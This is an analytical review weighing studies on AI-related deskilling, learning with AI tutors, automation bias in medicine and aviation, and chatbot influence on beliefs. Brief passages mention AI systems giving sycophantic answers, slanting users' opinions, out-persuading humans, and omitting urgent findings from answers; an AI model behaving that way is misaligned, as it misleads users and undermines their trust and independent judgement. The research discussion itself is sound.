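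This result weakens the case for lasting deskilling, but it does not contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using the tool. Their measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could not show a similar loss if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones. A modest loss remains possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher.

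In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. Those who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because over three years doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

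There is very little evidence on clinical deskilling outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that its search found direct evidence in only one study, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues.

### Critical thinking, essays and brain activity

On critical thinking, Bengio and colleagues rely on a survey by Michael Gerlich (2025), *AI Tools in Society*. Gerlich questioned 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical thinking. Cognitive offloading mediated the link, meaning that heavier users offloaded more and people who offloaded more scored lower. Bengio and colleagues correctly note that the scale was a self-assessment. Shen and Tamkin (2026) are less careful in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, where they cite the survey as linking frequent AI use to worse "critical thinking abilities", although Gerlich did not test those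 abilities.

The difference matters because the scale concerns behaviour. Someone who hands her research to a chatbot has fewer occasions to weigh up sources, so she may report doing it less even if she could do it as well as ever. People who dislike mental effort may also be more drawn to AI. Gerlich measured each person only once, so the analysis of offloading cannot show whether AI use or less critical thinking came first. The survey shows that heavy users describe themselves as less critical thinkers, which could be the case whether or not AI weakens critical thinking.

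*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, has had far more publicity. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and former unaided writers used ChatGPT.

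The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes move together. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. These differences did not fully disappear when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called the lasting effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the study's ambition but doubt many of its conclusions. They calculate that such a design needs about 159 participants. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. The discussion section of the Kosmyna paper also reverses the fourth session's findings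 on quoting from the results section.

The brain data are hard to interpret even if the statistics are sound. The study called a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so participants in a group with few such connections did not necessarily have less active brains. Kosmyna herself cautions in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It may come from deeper engagement, but also from inefficient thinking or overload.

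The results on quoting are easier to explain, since people remember their own sentences better than those a chatbot wrote for them. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group could quote as well as the people who used nothing. If every kind of outside help created a debt, that group should have had one too. The study gives some reason to think people are less involved in an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but a single session in which 18 people wrote on familiar topics can't show whether they become worse writers.

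Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay*, raised a more worrying possibility, that people who work with AI might lose skills, or fail to develop them, without noticing. They argued that an expert with a good AI assistant keeps getting good results, so she has no reason to notice that her own ability has slipped, and that a learner may mistake the assistant's competence for her own. This explains why people might not protect themselves, and it makes predictions that others can test, but the argument is theoretical and the paper has no new data. Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of over-reliance on AI dialogue systems on students' cognitive abilities*, reviewed research on students and linked over-reliance to weaker critical thinking and decision-making. Such a review is a useful summary of the field, but it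 can't establish that AI caused the weakness unless the studies it covers did.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments avoid much of this problem because participants are randomly given access to the AI. Nearly all of these experiments concern learning, so they provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills.

In the best-known experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students free access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students later did worse on their own than students who had practised without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers did less harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites Barcaui (2025) as finding a lasting loss of performance among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

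The study by Shen and Tamkin was a project of Anthropic, an AI company that makes coding assistants. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to produce the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

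The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper's figure is 17%. The group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unaided programmers ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to fix them themselves.

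They then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
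| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until it made sense | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, those who asked only about concepts took about as long as those who gradually handed all the work to the AI, and scored nearly twice as high.

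Shen and Tamkin write of an "erosion" of skills, but their participants had no prior knowledge of Trio, so they failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. They also had little reason to try, since they received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and the quiz came straight afterwards. The AI group rated their own learning lower than the unaided group did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. This bears on Macnamara's worry about awareness, because it suggests that, at least in this setting, people partly noticed what they had missed.

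*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, shows the same trade-off more starkly. Students with AI averaged 89% on the coding tasks, against 69% for those without, and finished one task in about half the time. But the students without AI did better on a quiz about the content, both immediately afterwards and at a later test. Immediately after the tasks, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI group. As with the MIT essays, the recall result is weak evidence about learning, because many of the AI group's lines were not really their own.

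The largest of these experiments, by Liu and colleagues, had 1,222 participants across three trials. In the first trial, everyone solved 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the control group, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that people who had used the AI gave up more easily.

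Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that trial. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since anyone could solve enough practice problems with the AI's help. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people again did worse after losing the AI.

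The smaller effect is probably more accurate. It is also unlikely to be a loss of skill in the ordinary sense, because people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The control group had practised on eleven problems that the AI group could hand over to the AI. The AI group may also have been annoyed at losing the tool or, as Liu and colleagues believe, have come to expect instant answers. Their pay did not depend on correct answers. Distinguishing missed practice from lost patience would require testing the same people again a few days later.

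### When AI builds skill

An older experiment found no such harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who wrote programs with Codex, an early code generator, made more progress and fewer errors than a group without it. A week later, with no AI, they did slightly better than the others, though the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that they alternated between producing code with AI and modifying code by hand, so they could not get through the course without understanding what Codex had written.

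AI-written explanations can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 trial with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, reports that AI supported the students' ability to manage their own learning when it was not allowed to give answers.

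In all of these cases, the learner still does the part of the work that trains the skill. That would explain why the same chatbot can help one student and hold back another, and why a better model does not necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT or between AI platforms, although a null result is only weak support.

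Three randomised trials from 2026 show that the effects of AI tutors can depend heavily on the setting. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons using Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). That is more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and the strongest pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools from the Khan Academy learning platform with an AI tutor, but the platform produced similar gains without the tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), by a different Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same course at an American university and reports that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades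 by 0.37 standard deviations.

The trials can't show whether a teacher, or any other single factor, makes the difference, because they also vary in the students' age, the tutor, the country and what the researchers measured. Google was also testing its own product. The Tennessee result is a reason for caution about the others, because a tutor can't build or damage students' skills if they ignore it.

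In everyday life, nobody plans how people use AI to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practice records that pointed more strongly to AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those with links to elite teams. The paper's explanation is that elite contests forbid AI and so select people who use it to add to their practice, while others use it to replace theirs. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests.

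Such records cover far more people than an experiment can, but nobody assigned these users to AI at random, and other things changed in those years, including the pandemic. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence, because companies can see millions of people using AI but not whether they are learning, while controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society.

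Some evidence suggests that people left to themselves will choose the less instructive way of using AI. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27% for hints or clarification. The people who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The two groups of AI users had done equally well on the test beforehand, though they may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

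Most of these experiments also used chat assistants, which leave some of the work to the user. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to decide what to ask, put the answer into their program and run it. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning from AI agents, which need even less human participation. They are particularly concerned about debugging, where their AI group fell furthest behind, because programmers who have AI write their code still have to notice when it is wrong.

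## Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's signal instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to let an AI system's mistakes through even when they haven't lost any skill. For example, a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked may have the skill to see that the mark is wrong and still go along with it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

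The definition covers two errors: omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns of dangerous drug combinations. A doctor makes an omission error if she prescribes two drugs that clash because no warning appeared. She makes a commission error if she cancels a drug because of a false warning, although the patient's notes show that the drug is safe. Looking up every warning would prevent the commission error but not the omission error, where there was no warning to prompt a check.

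Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it concerns how people watch a system rather than what they decide. A complacent operator checks the system too seldom, but makes no error if it works perfectly. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both and argued that they overlap because attention plays a large part in each. People with several tasks stop looking at the one the machine seems to be handling.

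A person can make a mistake by following a machine's advice without being biased. A driver who follows a reliable satnav into a road that closed an hour ago trusted it reasonably. Whether trust is justified depends on what the user knows of the system's record, how easily they could check its advice and how serious a mistake would be.

Unlike deskilling, automation bias occurs while the tool is in use. Bengio and colleagues write that it undermines competence by discouraging active reasoning and verification, but in the short run people still have the competence and don't use it. If this habit spreads across an institution, it can lead to passive loss of control.

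### What the aviation research found

Much of the safety report's account comes from research on cockpits. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

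Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted all six.

Excessive faith in the computer does not explain this, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both announcements and instructions, yet they still relied on it when it failed. Telling people that a system makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make them look for the mistakes.

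Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without. Skitka's figures imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the advantage would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about one event in five instead of roughly one in eight. Research on automation bias tends to concentrate on the failures, but people who show the bias may still do better with the aid than without it.

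Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also studied professional pilots, who flew simulated flights with opportunities for both errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested two groups to see whether people would check more carefully if they had to answer for the outcome, and reported that a sense of accountability helped. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found fewer errors among people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2000 paper for two explanations of why people follow bad advice: they overlook signs of error, and they consider the machine's judgement better than their own.

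Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) examined automation bias in medicine through a systematic review of 74 studies. They noted that software that advises doctors usually improves decisions overall but also introduces new errors. The size of the bias, they noted, depends on the task, the software's design and the user's trust and confidence. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, so experience does not reliably protect against it.

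Access to the right information does not always prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people follow wrong advice even after opening the reference that would have shown them it was wrong. Requiring people to open a second source may therefore not be enough to prevent these errors.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the older systems did not use AI. A cockpit alarm is also a poor model of a chatbot, which gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. Those reasons may give a careful user something to check, but they may also make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent and confident language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, though this has not yet been directly tested.

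### How much reliance is too much

Overreliance and underreliance are easier to measure than automation bias because they describe what people do, regardless of why. The overreliance rate is the share of an AI system's wrong answers that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and its user accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that she corrects every wrong answer she rejects, and replaces every right answer she rejects with a wrong one. She then spoils 4.5 right answers and corrects three wrong ones, so she is right 88.5% of the time. She would have been right 90% of the time if she had accepted every answer.

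If the same user has a system that is right only 60% of the time, then out of 100 answers she keeps 57 of the 60 right ones and corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones. She scores 69%, nine percentage points more than if she had accepted everything. With the better system, her checking lowers her score by one and a half points, although her overreliance rate is 70% with both systems.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *a* the share of right answers the user accepts and *w* the share of wrong answers she accepts. Her accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). She does better than the AI alone if she corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). This user does so only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. If the AI were right 99% of the time and she still caught 30% of its errors, she would have to reject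 fewer than about one right answer in 330 to do better than the AI alone.

This can make the term "overreliance" misleading as AI systems improve. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in a hundred, but her overreliance rate is 100%, the worst possible, because she accepts all of the system's wrong answers. In ordinary speech, "she over-relies on the system" means that she ought to rely on it less. The rate doesn't show that. Showing it would require comparing her accuracy with what she could realistically achieve by checking the answers, and the better the system, the harder it is for her to improve on it.

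There are good reasons for people to keep checking. The arithmetic treats all mistakes as equal, but a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital may sensibly accept more false alarms to catch a few more tumours. Users can also check selectively, where the stakes are high or the system is known to be weak. Their habits will also change as the system improves. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation is known to increase the rate of automation bias, so people make fewer mistakes in total but catch a smaller share of the ones that remain.

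Accuracy is also only part of what matters for autonomy. A user who accepts everything the system suggests may have chosen to delegate after looking into its record, or may merely click "accept" out of habit, and the data would be identical in either case.

### The annotation experiment

The safety report's most prominent evidence on automation bias is an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in both the key points of section 2.3.2 and the main text. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. A statement above each table gave a figure, for example that a company's emissions in 2020 were 533 "according to the AI", and the worker had to judge whether the statement was correct.

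The researchers, not an AI system, wrote these statements and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made on the same kind of task. They varied three things at random: whether workers who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus of 75 pence. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

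Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues report this correctly but omit that these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort made workers more reluctant to reject any suggestion, which prevented about as many mistakes as it caused.

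Bengio and colleagues also say that participants with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors. That finding comes from a smaller group, the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on AI a week before, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The design also favoured sceptics. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a person who distrusted all of them would have done fairly well. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions than the enthusiasts did, so they might have scored lower with a system that was right 95% of the time.

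Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have had little effect because it was small and 90% of people could not win it. People who had just seen the "AI" get three tables wrong were about as likely to trust it on the fourth as people who had seen it get three right. Bengio and colleagues describe this experiment in the same paragraph where they write, citing other studies, that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. They do not mention that this experiment, the largest they describe, found no such effect. Three tables may be too few to form an impression, but the result still makes their claim less certain than they suggest.

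A more basic problem, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody did the task without suggestions. Workers caught 82% of the errors that were misspelt numbers, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. One correct suggestion also depended on a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. People who don't understand a rule will miss violations of it whoever made the suggestion. The experiment is adequate evidence that effort and attitude affect how people review suggestions, but it doesn't show how far workers deferred to the AI rather than being confused by the tables.

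### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. The system suggested the right category for each of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

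Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they chose the wrong category more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

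This is a large effect in people doing their own job, and it is hard to explain away entirely. But here too the AI was fake, and it was wrong on 12 of 40 images, an error rate that *Augmentation or erosion?* notes is far above that of systems in clinical use. No patient depended on the answers. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images without one. Even when the suggestion was right, they chose a different category about a fifth of the time, so the same people relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others.

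*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, supports part of the result. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI that marks possible aneurysms, or bulges in an artery. Of the scans on which the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. This last finding differs from the mammography result, which may reflect an easier task, a more believable AI error in the mammography study or this study's small sample.

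Both studies concern actively wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. Still, the comparison is direct because the same readers saw the same cancers, and it suggests that a missing mark can mislead readers as badly as a wrong one.

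It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and did similarly badly with both labels. Automation bias may be mostly the ordinary difficulty of disagreeing with an adviser who seems competent. It would still be harmful, because one AI system can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals, which no colleague could do.

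Measured rates of automation bias also depend on how researchers define it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors, classifies a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This counts trainees as biased even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Distinguishing the AI's influence from a trainee's own error requires a comparison with unaided answers.

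### Doctors advised by language models

Neither the annotation experiment nor the mammography study tested a working AI system, let alone a general-purpose one. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless claim, in the heading above this research, that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". The best support for that claim among the studies they cite is Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models and critically evaluating their output.

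Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed. The group with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

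Those averages cover both the three sound cases and the three flawed ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it still diagnosed roughly 62% of the flawed ones correctly. That is a serious drop from 90%, but far from following ChatGPT blindly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group never saw the errors.

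Qazi and colleagues showed that trained physicians who are free to ignore a real chatbot's text do worse when that text contains planted errors. The trial doesn't show that training in AI fails to help, though it is sometimes read that way, because all the physicians had been trained and untrained ones might have done worse still. It also had no group without AI. ChatGPT's own mistakes might be easier or harder to spot than the planted ones, and they would presumably be rarer than three in six.

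Other trials have found underreliance instead. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians complex cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. If the physicians had shown strong automation bias, their scores should have moved much closer to the model's. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the study did not test either explanation.

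Doctors using AI did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models that give second opinions, summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it at the start or after their own assessment. However, they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In another trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, but they took longer and had no automatic advantage over GPT-4 alone.

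*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. The team built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. In the part of the study with doctors, the language model Llama 4 Scout wrote CORA's answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. After each one, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could then change their own answer.

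With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and only one physician did worse with the system. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians did not defer indiscriminately, since they would then have abandoned nearly all of their own right answers when CORA was wrong.

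CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved if they had accepted all its advice. They rejected correct advice that would have fixed a wrong answer 61 times, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. In this study, underreliance therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers as overreliance did.

Citations influenced physicians both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When CORA was right, physicians who thought a citation supported its answer adopted it 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. These last groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at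 random, so the cases with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, the physicians were looking at the evidence, as safety advice usually recommends. They went wrong when the evidence looked good but the answer was wrong, and it is debatable whether "automation bias" is the right name for that.

| Study | Source of the advice | How often it was wrong | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
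| Skitka | Simulated monitoring aid | 12 of 100 events | A separate group |
| Beck and colleagues | Suggestions the researchers wrote | 4 of 7 scored tables | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggestions from a pretended AI system | 12 of 40 mammograms | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, with errors inserted for one group | 3 of 6 cases in that group | None |
| Chanda and colleagues | Search system using Llama 4 | 92 of 736 decisions | The same doctors beforehand |

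CORA was also the only system in the table whose errors occurred naturally, and only the flight simulator's aid made errors less often. Narrow medical systems can be even more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), while pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477. Even if the pathologists had accepted all 120 wrong predictions, their corrections would have outnumbered those errors by about four to one. An experiment in which half of the advice is bad shows how people respond to bad advice, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is bad.

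The physicians who used CORA had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's, which may have made them more willing to stand by their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that people defer more when they see a language model's recommendation first, and that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw explanations first.

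The type of model may matter too. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent that uses tools to gather evidence with a model that only reasons. Physicians ranked the outputs by how far they would rely on them. For the reasoning model, the paper reports rates of 27.4% for trust in incorrect outputs and 52.9% for distrust of correct ones. The two errors combined were significantly less common with the agent. The rankings show only how physicians said they would act, but they agree with other recent evidence that doctors are both too trusting and too suspicious of AI.

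### Longer answers and silent omissions

In most experiments with language models, researchers plant a wrong answer and test whether people follow it. They have studied omission errors less, although every sentence in a chatbot's answer can be accurate while the answer still leaves out something important.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested how often AI models leave out an urgent finding when asked about a different one. He wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing the heart and lungs. When asked to report every significant finding, the four models he tested mentioned the urgent problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent problem in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

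A radiologist who had read the scan herself would probably notice the omission, but one who read only the answer would have no reason to suspect it. Shin expects the two weaknesses to compound each other, but his experiments involved no human readers who could test this. The problem is partly avoidable. One leading model in his wider tests resisted the effect, and in 24 scenarios a second AI system, asked to look for anything missing, restored every finding that the first had left out.

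Coding agents make overreliance even harder to measure. All of the experiments above gave people one answer at a time, which they could accept or reject. An agent may give its user thousands of lines of code that are mostly right, with a summary of what it has done and which tests it has run. A programmer who reads only the summary is in the position of Skitka's students, who watched the aid instead of the gauges, and will miss any fault the summary leaves out. There is also no obvious way to compute an overreliance rate when she accepts the whole change, asks for two corrections and overlooks a third fault. Researchers could plant known faults in an agent's work and count how many reviewers find, but they would also need a comparison group that checks the same code without the agent's summary.

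## How chatbots influence what users believe

A chatbot's influence on opinions is harder to assess than its factual errors. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, someone can later show that it was wrong. If a person's view of the death penalty moves towards a chatbot's, there is no agreed answer to compare it with, and the person may be happy with the change. Any harm is to what Bengio and colleagues call authenticity, which requires that people's values and motives be their own.

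Bengio and colleagues write that poor or biased information, such as errors and sycophantic answers from AI systems, distorts how people form beliefs and values, and makes it harder for them to reason well.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also credits AI with making medicine and science easier to follow. One paper it cites, David Markowitz's *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), found that people understood research better from summaries by GPT-4 than from the more complex ones published with the papers. But lay readers usually can't tell whether such a summary is accurate, so a clear summary can mislead them when it is wrong.

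### Influence without a persuader

The safety report treats deliberate manipulation, in which someone uses AI to change people's minds, as malicious use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which draws on 16,088 conversations, reports that leading models shifted political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did.

The paragraph on information environments also covers unplanned influence. A model may favour some opinions because they were common in its training text, and users may adopt them. This accidental slant is neither manipulation nor deception, so it threatens authenticity only if authenticity also depends on whether a user would stand by her view if she knew how she had formed it.

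Some evidence suggests that people absorb unintended biases from AI systems. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems, including a widely used image generator, become more biased themselves. In most other experiments, researchers biased the AI on purpose, so the results show what effects a bias can have but not how large the unintended biases in real products are.

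### Writing with a slanted assistant

The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites one experiment in which writing with what it calls a chatbot shifted people's opinions. The tool was an autocomplete. The report discusses the experiment under automation bias, but nobody in it was ignoring evidence of a mistake, so it is more useful as evidence about authenticity (whether people's beliefs are their own).

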